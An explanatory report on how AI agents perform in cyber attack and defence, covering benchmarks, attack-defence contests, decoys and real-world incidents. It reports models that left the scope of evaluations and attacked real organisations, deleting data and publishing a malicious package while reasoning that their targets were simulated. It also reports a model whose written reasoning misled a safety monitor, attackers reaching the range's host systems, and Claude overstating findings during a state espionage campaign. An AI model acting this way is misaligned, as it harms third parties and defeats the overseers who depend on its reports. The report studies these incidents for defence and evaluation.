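The agent completed 90%, 88% and 86% of recoveries in the three scenarios, while the best of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 72%, 67% and 60%. Its planning took 80 to 107 minutes on average, longer than any of those models took. The 90% is surprising because the agent had identified only 60% of the attack steps in that scenario. A recovery counted as successful if its commands completed all six stages and passed their checks in the twin. It isn't clear that those checks would reveal damage from a step the agent had missed.

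The scenarios don't test unfamiliar attacks either. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on what appears to be the same collection of 68,000 incidents, and Hammar's team ran every kind of attack in the three scenarios when producing its original examples. A better test would leave some kinds of attack out of the training data and score the recovery on a network that differs in places from the agent's copy.

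## Opponents who change the network or lay false trails

During an attack, an opponent can make an agent's knowledge of a network outdated by changing passwords, closing paths or planting false information. Practising on the same network beforehand doesn't fully prepare the agent, because the changes depend partly on what the agent does.

Long attacks suffer most. Suppose an attack relies on five facts about the network, the agent learned each one three hours before needing it, and the defender changes each of those things about once every ten hours. If the changes are random and independent, the chance that all five facts still hold when the agent needs them is

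e^(−5 × 3/10) ≈ 22%

The other 78% of attempts can still succeed if the agent notices which fact is out of date and finds a replacement. A test on a static network doesn't measure this ability.

### Agents that attack and defend at once

In an attack-and-defence contest, two teams receive identical vulnerable machines, and each protects its own while trying to break into the other's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran 23 such matches on Hack The Box, with Claude Sonnet 4 playing for both teams (*Cybersecurity AI*, 2025). Each team had an attacking agent, which knew only the rival machine's address, and a defending agent, which had full control of the team's own machine. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams earned up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping their services running.

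| Outcome | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both, and the rival never got in | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' apparent advantage over the attackers disappears when they also have to keep the services running. Of the 25 defenders that patched something, 14 lost availability points. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

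The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' interpretation of the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between 28.3% and 23.9% runs from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

Patching also did little to keep rivals out. According to the match-by-match results, attackers got into 8 of the 25 machines whose defenders had patched something (32%) and 5 of the 21 whose defenders had patched nothing (24%). Some machines probably had flaws that both sides could find easily, and some patches probably came too late or fixed the wrong flaw, so the higher rate presumably doesn't mean that patching helped attackers. Every match had a defender, so the study can't show how much a defender reduces an attacker's chances. People also had to redirect the agents at times.

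In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) held 20-minute contests between models on ten machines. They entered alias1, a model made by their employer, Alias Robotics. Against GPT-5, alias1 won on two machines, tied on four and lost on four. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won on three, tied on five and lost on two. Attackers had little success, and services frequently broke or went down.

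The researchers contrast success rates of 20–40% in these contests with scores above 70% on security quizzes, and conclude that knowledge doesn't carry over to live opponents. But a win rate depends on the opponent. Two excellent, evenly matched agents would tie every time, giving each a win rate of zero. The broken services are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. They also report that their own agent scored 2.6 times as much as the next best, but they compare its best scores from four matchups with each rival's scores from one.

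### The claim that attackers' success fell to 0–55%

Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that attackers' success fell from 41–100% without a defender to 0–55% when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The figures come from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Alias Robotics, the University of Naples and CYBER RANGES, which supplies security exercises. Both companies benefit if customers want this kind of test, and Alias Robotics uses the results to promote alias2-mini, its small defensive model.

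Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in every defended run. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, and the paper gives one result for each combination. In the two larger exercises, the defender had administrator passwords, full documentation of the network and a 30-minute head start.

| Network | Where the defenders worked | Attacker's result with no defender | Against Opus 4.6 | Against alias2-mini |
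|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 machines | All machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 machines | One machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 | 18–20 |
| 30 machines | All machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Company exercise | Whole network | 11 of 13 machines | 6 | 11 |
| Military exercise | Whole network | 16 machines, some outside the original 15 | 0 | 0 |

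According to the paper, the 0–55% range covers all the scenarios it evaluated, but several results in the table fall outside it. When the defender was on only one machine, the attacker still got 60–70% of the flags. In the company exercise, as many machines were lost with alias2-mini defending as with no defender. The 55% is probably the 6 machines lost in that exercise with Opus 4.6 defending, divided by the 11 lost with no defender.

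The zeros on the 30-machine network occurred because the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The test didn't score availability, so shutting down the network counted as a perfect defence. The defenders did most of the blocking within the first 15 minutes, before an unopposed attacker would have captured its first flag. These runs are therefore weak evidence of how an agent performs when its knowledge goes out of date halfway through an attack.

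The zeros in the military exercise are hard to credit to the defenders. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over five sessions, and it controlled only three machines after the first session, which lasted just over four hours. The two defended runs lasted only about seven and five hours. In the shorter one, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own computer, watched the wrong part of the network and never noticed the attack. The attacker still got nowhere because strong passwords and limits on login attempts were already in place.

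Opus 4.6 did much better as a defender in that exercise. It detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours looking for a way around the block without finding one.

The company exercise is the best test of how an agent copes when its information goes out of date. Opus 4.6, defending the network, changed all the passwords in the company's Windows domain but left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new domain passwords. The attacker got into the monitoring system, found a new administrator password and took over the domain. This took 12 hours and 9 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 11 minutes when nobody defended the network.

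The changes slowed the attacker but didn't stop it, and it recovered when its old route closed. The size of the delay is uncertain because each condition was run only once. The reduction from 11 machines to 6 is even weaker evidence, because an earlier undefended session also ended with 6 after several workstations crashed.

Defenders can also disrupt their own work by changing the network. In the company exercise, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, six times as fast as Opus 4.6 (the paper reports ten times). Four hours in, it changed the login settings on its own computer, locked itself out and could do nothing more.

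When a route was blocked, attacking agents sometimes went outside the exercise. Some attacked the systems that hosted the range, and one read the defender's instructions, including its passwords, from a computer the two agents shared. The researchers then declared those systems out of bounds and gave each side its own computer. In sessions longer than eight hours, the scaffold's summaries left out passwords and other findings, and the agent repeated work it had already done. An agent with this problem may struggle to tell whether a password has changed or its summary left out the right one.

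Restricting what a defending agent may do can keep it from shutting down everything. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes software that carries out an agent's request only if the action is on an approved list. In 18 trials against an attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group, the defenders contained the attack 13 times. In four other trials, the software rejected the agent's report because it wasn't in the required format, and in the remaining one the agent chose to do nothing. These results are compatible with a true success rate of about 47% to 90%.

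### Decoys

Decoys, such as the fake services in CAGE-2, can distract an intruder. They can also reveal one, because nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake machine, account or password. For example, the thirty-person firm's administrator might leave the password for a non-existent backup account in a file on the clerk's laptop. Anyone who tries it is almost certainly an intruder, so the alert is far more reliable than most alerts from ordinary logs.

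LLM agents may be especially easy to deceive because they read and act on whatever text their environment returns. *Optional Traps* (2026) sets out to test this idea. The weakness isn't limited to attacking agents, since planted text misled defending agents in OpenSec.

*Perry* (2025) reports an early experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the attacker, stole data in 2 of 10 trials without decoys and in none of 30 trials across three decoy arrangements. If decoys made no difference, both successes would still fall in the ten trials without them about 6% of the time, so this is only moderate evidence that decoys prevent theft. Decoys had a much clearer effect on the agent's behaviour, with about 90% of its commands going to them.

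Later studies have found both small and large effects. A defence called Agent-Trap, which puts fake web addresses beside a vulnerable one, lowered attackers' success rate from 95.8% to 79.2%, according to the review of earlier work in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026). That paper proposes a defence that uses decoys to lure the attacker into an isolated copy of the service, where it can do no harm. With this defence, Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real service in 5 of 40 runs, down from 26 of 40 without it. A second attacker, ARTEX, went from 20 successes to none, though some of its runs were invalid.

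The isolated copy may work better because a fake address only adds a wrong option, while the copy takes the attacker away from the real service. But the two studies used different attackers and targets, so we can't be sure the design explains the difference.

Studies of decoys also need a suitable baseline. If researchers compare a network full of decoys with an undefended one, they may credit the decoys with stopping attacks that a routine update would have stopped with less effort. *Optional Traps* therefore examines whether decoys still reduce data theft after ordinary hardening, and whether agents interact with them at all when they can reach a real weakness.

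### Attackers that expect to be deceived

Most of these experiments used attackers that had no particular reason to suspect a trap. *Rouxii* (2026) criticises earlier studies for this, including one that reported protecting all eleven of its CTF machines, and examines how well deception works against an agent equipped to recognise it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites findings by other researchers that suitable prompts can make agents good at spotting decoys.

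Suppose a network has two real weaknesses and eight decoys that look like them. An agent that picks at random has a 20% chance of trying a real weakness first. If the agent recognises and skips each decoy with 90% probability, that chance rises to about 77%. Decoys that worked very well against one model could therefore fail against another that is better at recognising them, even if the new model is no better at breaking into real systems.

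Models released since most of these tests may well be more suspicious. Mathur reports that the two Astra models adapted to unfamiliar problems on Zero Energy, and an agent needs the same ability to work out that a password has changed or a server is fake. But none of the decoy studies described here tested an Astra model, and the newest Claude model in them, Opus 4.8, still fell for the isolated copy in many of its runs.

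Fake passwords should be harder for an agent to detect than fake servers. An agent can identify a fake server by examining it carefully if the server behaves oddly, but the obvious way to check a password is to try it, and trying a fake one triggers an alert. A suspicious agent could ignore every password it finds, but then it would also lose the use of the real ones. Decoys can therefore be useful even against an attacker that knows about them.

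Isolating machines and changing passwords don't depend on fooling the attacker, so suspicion helps an attacker less here than it does against false trails. A more capable attacker may still be better at finding what the defender forgot, as Opus 4.6 did with the monitoring system.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests that include defending agents will remain hard as AI improves, because attackers and defenders use the same models. This assumes that better models help both sides about equally, which their experiments don't test. Recent models have improved less in the LEGION investigations than in attack tests. If that pattern continues, attackers will gain more from each new model than defenders.

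### What a human security team would add

After testing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI acknowledged that its undefended ranges didn't penalise an agent for setting off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the institute planned to simulate networks with monitoring on each machine and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has the monitoring, but nobody responds to what it detects.

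An agent has no reason to be quiet if no defender responds to it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their attacker to be stealthy, but it made 6,192 password guesses in one exercise and set off thousands of alerts in the other. They therefore think their results exaggerate how easily a defender would detect a real attacker. A quieter agent would probably work more slowly, so the institute's completion times might also underestimate how long an attack on a monitored network would take.

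According to Mathur, the institute says a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" a security team. Outpacing it depends heavily on how long the attack takes. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of noticing an attack in each hour and stops it as soon as it does. An attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape notice about 1% of the time. The chance rises to 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours and 57% for its fastest run of 5.3 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be much more dangerous to a firm with a team like this.

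The 10% figure is made up, and one of the main reasons to use human defenders is to measure the real one. AI defenders can also react to an attacker, and they are cheap enough to run many times, but we don't know whether they notice the same things or make the same mistakes as a human team. Human defenders can also phone the clerk to ask whether she was working at three in the morning.

A useful test would run the same attacking agent on the same network for the same amount of time, with and without a team defending the network. It should also score the team on keeping services available. The team shouldn't know when or whether an attack will come, because people watch more closely when they expect one. Skilled human attackers should attempt the same network, to show whether an agent is easier or harder for the team to catch than a person.

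Such a test would be expensive. Four people on duty throughout twelve 15-hour attacks would work 720 hours in total, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The team would also learn from each attack, so its later results would be weaker evidence of how it handles an unfamiliar opponent. Using a new team each time would avoid this, but twelve runs would then require 48 defenders, and more for the nights without an attack.

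## Agents on real networks

Real networks have features that test designers tend to leave out, such as forgotten old systems, employees who work odd hours and unplanned changes. They also have owners, who suffer if an agent makes a mistake.

Evidence from the field is harder to interpret than a test result. There is usually no control, because nobody repeats an intrusion without the agent for comparison. Failures often go uncounted, since attackers don't publish theirs and victims may not notice them. The company that developed the model usually has the best records and decides what outsiders see. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact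 the review, although it redacted nothing.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

The *International AI Safety Report* had to rely on a developer's account for the case closest to a fully automated attack. In that account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

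The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each operation into small tasks for several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords on other machines, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

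The 80–90% figure measures the agents' share of the work, which may differ from how much the operation depended on them. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operators rejected a proposal or corrected a mistake. If they often did, a few minutes of human work may have been essential. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and pattern of requests to Claude, and it could not see work that the attackers did without Claude.

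Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Unlike a CTF, a real network has no flag to confirm that a stolen document is valuable.

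We can't tell how good the agents were from the number of successes. If the handful of successes was five out of 30, the success rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 35%. But Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them, so some attacks may have ended early. We also don't know how many of the 30 targets the same group would have broken into without AI.

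The campaign shows that agents could make progress on networks where no test designer had planted a route. The techniques were probably more familiar to the agents than the networks were, because the attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools.

The operators also misled Claude by saying that they worked for legitimate security firms and that it was helping to test defences. This deception lasted until the sustained activity triggered detection.

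### Searching government code for flaws

There is less field evidence about defence. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, published in June 2026, describes a month-long trial by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly with specialists from AISI and the NCSC and used frontier models to scan public government code for flaws. The models didn't monitor live networks or respond to intrusions, so the trial covers only one part of defence.

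The teams built their own scaffolds. One team sent each codebase through six stages, with each stage challenging the results of the one before. In one case, the agent lowered a finding's severity after it established that a backup mechanism existed. A member of the team still checked every line and dealt with false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had models investigate the results and work out whether several small weaknesses could combine into an attack.

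The trial produced 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. Some were critical weaknesses that could have let outsiders bypass logins, reach data or run their own code. The departments fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

The true cost of a useful finding was higher than £32, because departments already knew about some of the weaknesses and had protections in place. The published account doesn't give the number of new ones. The £13,000 also excludes staff time. If two people from each organisation had spent one day a week on the trial for four weeks, that would add 72 working days, which would probably cost more than the tokens.

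The account gives no false-positive rate, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. No team searched the same code without AI, so we can't tell how much the models added to what skilled staff with ordinary scanners would have found.

The trial is also weak evidence of how agents perform in unfamiliar situations. The code had passed extensive checks before publication, so any new flaws were ones that earlier reviewers had missed. But the code was public, so the models may have seen it in training. They could also read the source code, which many attackers cannot do. That access may explain why they could connect a service's business logic with its technical details, while agents failed on business logic flaws in Bouchari and colleagues' web challenges.

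The UK Government concludes that scaffold design mattered more than model choice, and that models did best on tightly scoped tasks within a structured process. This fits the claim that agents are better at narrow tasks, although the published account includes no measured comparison with broader ones. A second phase will include closed-source code, which the models are much less likely to have seen.

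### Exercises that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, which suggests that agents can compromise real systems without a human attacker directing them. Anthropic responded by searching its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

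The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and victim. All took place during CTF challenges that Irregular had built. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

The models failed by attacking targets that were never part of the exercise. They had the skill to cope with real systems. They broke in with basic techniques, and the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

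Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this is weak evidence of how often a model would make the same mistake, because most of those runs probably never brought the model close to a real target. A more useful rate would count only the runs in which the exercise had stalled and a real organisation was within reach, but Anthropic doesn't give that number.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. This search had no alert to start from, and Claude did part of it by reviewing the 9.2 million records that an initial scan had flagged.

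### How the three models judged the signs

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for the name of a user in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with nearly the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records, deleted an account and stopped only when the system no longer responded. Claude made the same mistake in three other runs of the same challenge.

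Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, all probably belonging to security vendors that scan new packages. One system leaked its login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into that vendor's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet was real. It then talked itself out of this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. The date was correct, but it was later than the model's training data. Because this is true of any current date, the same kind of error could recur on any real network.

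The third model, an unreleased research model, reached the real internet while looking for its target, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. It used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It then broke into a system that it took for another contestant's target. About 600 actions after finishing its tests, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

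| | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the target | A real company taking part in the exercise | Part of a simulated internet | Part of a replica, until late in the run |
| Attempts to check | Almost never questioned its permission | No systematic tests | Many tests, wrong conclusion |
| End of the run | Target stopped responding | Session timed out | Model stopped by itself |

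In July, Anthropic noted that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, and thought this might mean that more advanced models respond better. Later tests weakened that interpretation. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Suppose that every further ten actions brought another independent 5.5% chance of stopping. The chance of stopping within 100 actions would then be

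1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the model's decisions were closely related instead, a model that continued once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. In either case, luck was part of the reason the original run ended when it did.

### Three explanations

A model may attack a real organisation during an exercise for three main reasons. It may mistakenly believe that the target is simulated or that it has permission. It may realise that neither is true but find a reason to continue. Or it may pursue its goal regardless of whether the target is real or it has permission.

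These explanations predict different responses to new evidence. A model that is sincerely mistaken should change its mind and its behaviour when it sees good evidence that the target is real, while a model that pursues its goal regardless may change its mind but will carry on. A correct belief that a model has set aside is harder to detect, because the model may act just like one that is simply mistaken. Researchers have to look for contradictions in what it says, or for signs in its internal activity.

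Anthropic tested these predictions by restarting the models from points in the original records with altered evidence.

Opus 4.7 correctly judged that the company was real but wrongly acted as though it had permission to attack it. In replays, it acted against the company 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, nearly all of which was reading without changing anything, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. When asked who had authorised the attack, the model always conceded that nobody had, but it hardly ever considered the question unprompted.

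A mistaken belief also explains much of the research model's behaviour. The model always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when the statement said that the internet was simulated. But it had reached its belief in a biased way. In its reasoning, it treated 31% of the evidence from its tests as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy of the model, shown each piece on its own, classified 66% that way.

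The model also had no way to give up. When Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task, the model used it in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The fourth incident also suggests that this mattered. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It tried seven more times during the run, and in the meantime it broke into a third party's machine.

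The evidence on Mythos 5 is the most worrying and the hardest to interpret. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as before. The model seems to have pursued its goal whether or not it thought the target might be real.

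In every replay, however, telling the model outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. A model that didn't care whether its victims were real would have had no reason to change course. Mythos 5 seems to have continued as long as it was unsure whether they were real, though that uncertainty should have been enough to stop it.

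In one exchange, Mythos 5 was asked how likely it was that its target was real, and gave a probability of 5%. When asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. Even if 5% was its honest estimate, the attack would have been hard to justify. A 5% chance of doing $100,000 of damage to a real firm, for example, is an expected loss of $5,000, and capturing a flag in an exercise would not benefit anyone harmed.

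### How much the prompt excuses

The models had good reason to begin with the belief that they were in a simulation, because the prompt said so. Security exercises also often include realistic details. But that belief should have weakened as evidence accumulated. Suppose that a model starts out 99% sure that everything is simulated, and then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet. The odds that the internet is real become

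(1/99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.5

which is a probability of about 71%. With invented numbers, this shows only that a strong initial belief can be reasonable and still not survive a modest amount of evidence.

Mythos 5, by contrast, became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Evidence that real systems might be affected had grown stronger in the meantime, so the model honestly updating its beliefs can't easily explain the decline.

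Separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed each output the model had received, without its context, and judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had not read the prompt's statement that there was no internet access. They were also answering a direct question, while the original model often didn't address the subject.

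The models' own recent actions also seem to have influenced them. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder about the task's scope was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

### What the records can and cannot show

The records show what the models did, and the replays show which evidence changed their behaviour, but neither directly shows what the models believed. In July, Anthropic said that the models held a false belief about their environment and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, it withdrew the stronger claims because they relied on what Claude said it believed.

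Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 correctly believed the environment was real but set that belief aside. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words described the environment as real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model called it simulated. But these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive. This is the least well supported of the three explanations for Mythos 5's behavior.

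The replays have limits too. Each began with a record that included the model's earlier actions, so the model may partly have been continuing a pattern. Language models classified most of the answers, and Anthropic could not check all of them by hand.

A model's written reasoning can mislead other AI systems that read it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50% of them.

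Almost everything known about these incidents comes from Anthropic, although the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR with wide access to records and staff. METR's November report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in research and was separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Why the mistake is hard to test for

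Many of the models' training environments were simulated, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain. That assumption was often correct in training but is dangerous on a real network, which is a clear case of distribution shift. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause. Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest behaviour by claiming the environment was simulated in about 0.025% of its training episodes, and the rate fell as training went on.

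Different training may reduce the problem. Anthropic had built some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now thinks leaving them out was a mistake. A version trained on a wider range of such tasks scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

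Newer models also did better when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated.

In this test, they were right. A simulation can show whether a model behaves recklessly once it decides that nothing is real, but not whether it would recognise a real network. A better test might use live servers that the testers own, connected to the public internet and containing no one else's data. A model that called those servers simulated would be wrong, and its mistake would harm only the testers. The testers would have to block access to everyone else's systems and check that the block worked before they started.

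## Why the same error rate affects attackers and defenders differently

A mistake usually does more harm to a defender than to an attacker. An attacking agent that sends a malformed request wastes a few tokens and can try again, while a defending agent that isolates the wrong machine stops somebody from working. An agent that fails nine times in ten may therefore be good enough for attack, and one that is right 95% of the time may still be too unreliable to defend a network alone.

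### How retries add up

Let s be the chance that one attempt at an attack succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, for example because the defender notices it and shuts the attacker out. The attacker either succeeds at once or fails, survives the failure and is back at the start. With unlimited attempts, the chance P of eventual success is therefore

P = s + (1 − s)(1 − d)P

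and solving for P gives

P = s / (s + d(1 − s))

With invented values for s and d, the results are:

| Success per attempt (s) | d = 0 | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% |

An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts is certain to get in eventually if failures have no consequences, but it has only an 18% chance if half of its failures end the campaign. The odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on a single attempt divided by d, the share of failures that end the campaign, so halving d helps the attacker as much as doubling the single-attempt odds. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised fixing vulnerabilities within hours, which lowers s, the success rate per attempt. Its advice, as listed by Infosecurity Magazine, also includes rapid detection and response, which should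 raise d.

The formula holds only if s and d stay the same throughout, but an attacker may learn from failures and a defender may repair the flaw. The attacker must also be able to recognise success and never run out of time or money. Money may not be much of an obstacle, since ten attempts would cost about $1,680 at $168 per run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy.

The most important assumption is that attempts are independent. Suppose two agents each succeed in 10% of single attempts across many firms. The first has a 10% chance on every attempt at every firm. The second always breaks into one firm in ten and never into the rest, because those require something it doesn't know. If d is zero, the first agent eventually gets into every firm, but the second never gets into more than 10% of them. More generally, if an agent can succeed against only a share q of its targets, and its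 success rate per attempt on those is s, its average chance of eventual success is q × s / (s + d(1 − s)).

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure in every attempt at Zero Energy may be a shared failure of this kind, but a few failures can't establish that. An agent with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all of twelve independent attempts 78% of the time. Unlike an agent with no chance, it would eventually get in if it could retry without limit or penalty.

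Unfamiliarity seems more likely to cause failures that recur than random ones. A syntax error may not happen again on the next attempt, but an agent that misunderstands an application's rules will probably do so every time. The attacker could switch to another model, though this won't help if both models have the same weakness.

### Unreliable tools in an attacker's hands

The value of d is zero when an attacker works on a private copy of a program, because the intended victim sees none of the attempts. The attacker can search the copy for flaws and test attacks on it as often as the budget allows, then use only an attack that has worked. The first live attempt may therefore be much more likely to succeed than a typical attempt during the search.

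Many criminals also don't need to break into one particular firm. In the example with an 18% chance per firm, an attacker who tries 20 similar firms has about a 98% chance of getting into at least one, if the results are independent and no firm warns the others. A spy who needs a particular firm's files has only an 18% chance. A failed attempt also does more harm to an attacker who relies on a zero-day, since a defender who notices the attempt may report the flaw and get it fixed everywhere.

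Companies that host models can also raise d. Anthropic banned accounts during the 2025 espionage campaign, and a ban can interrupt an attacker's work on every target at once, though it doesn't affect someone running an open-weight model on their own computers. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC expects the spread of AI-enabled tools to enable more state and non-state actors to break into networks. These tools can be unreliable and still be useful to those who attack many poorly monitored targets.

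### A thousand alerts

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, a defending agent receives 1,000 alerts, of which 10 come from real attacks. The agent contains 90% of the real attacks and wrongly acts on 5% of the benign alerts.

Correct containments: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Wrongful containments: 0.05 × 990 ≈ 50

The agent handles about 95% of the alerts correctly, but only about 15% of its containments are correct. Detecting all ten attacks would raise that share only to 17%. The agent would have to act on no more than about 0.9% of the benign alerts for correct containments to be at least as common as incorrect ones.

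The base-rate fallacy here is to overlook how rare real attacks are. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, gives an example in which real attacks are again 1% of cases and the detector is wrong 10% of the time. About 92% of its alarms are false. Halving the error rate on benign cases, as in the example above, only reduces this to 85%.

Axelsson (2000) made the original argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a network about the size of the thirty-person firm's. He assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if a detector caught every malicious record and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, 98% of the alarms would be false.

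Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the agent does. In the earlier example, containing a real attack prevented a $50,000 loss, and wrongly isolating a laptop cost $500. For every 1,000 alerts, nine correct containments would then save $450,000, and 50 wrongful ones would cost $25,000. If the agent isolated the directory server each time, at $20,000 per mistake, the 50 mistakes would cost $1 million. Wrongly isolating laptops would still be annoying, since each of the thirty employees would lose a laptop for a morning more than once, on average.

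The 5% error rate may also be optimistic, given how often every model in OpenSec contained something harmless, though OpenSec's rates aren't directly comparable.

### Which actions to automate

Official guidance also bases the use of automation on an action's consequences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends limiting autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, changes to a system's state, and destructive or irreversible recovery steps. The Canadian, British and New Zealand cyber security centres co-authored the guidance, according to NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand centre.

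The thirty-person firm might apply these principles as follows:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Search logs and save copies of evidence | The agent |
| Isolate one staff laptop for an hour | The agent, under a rule approved in advance; access returns automatically unless a person extends the isolation |
| Isolate the file server or the directory server | A person, after the agent proposes it |
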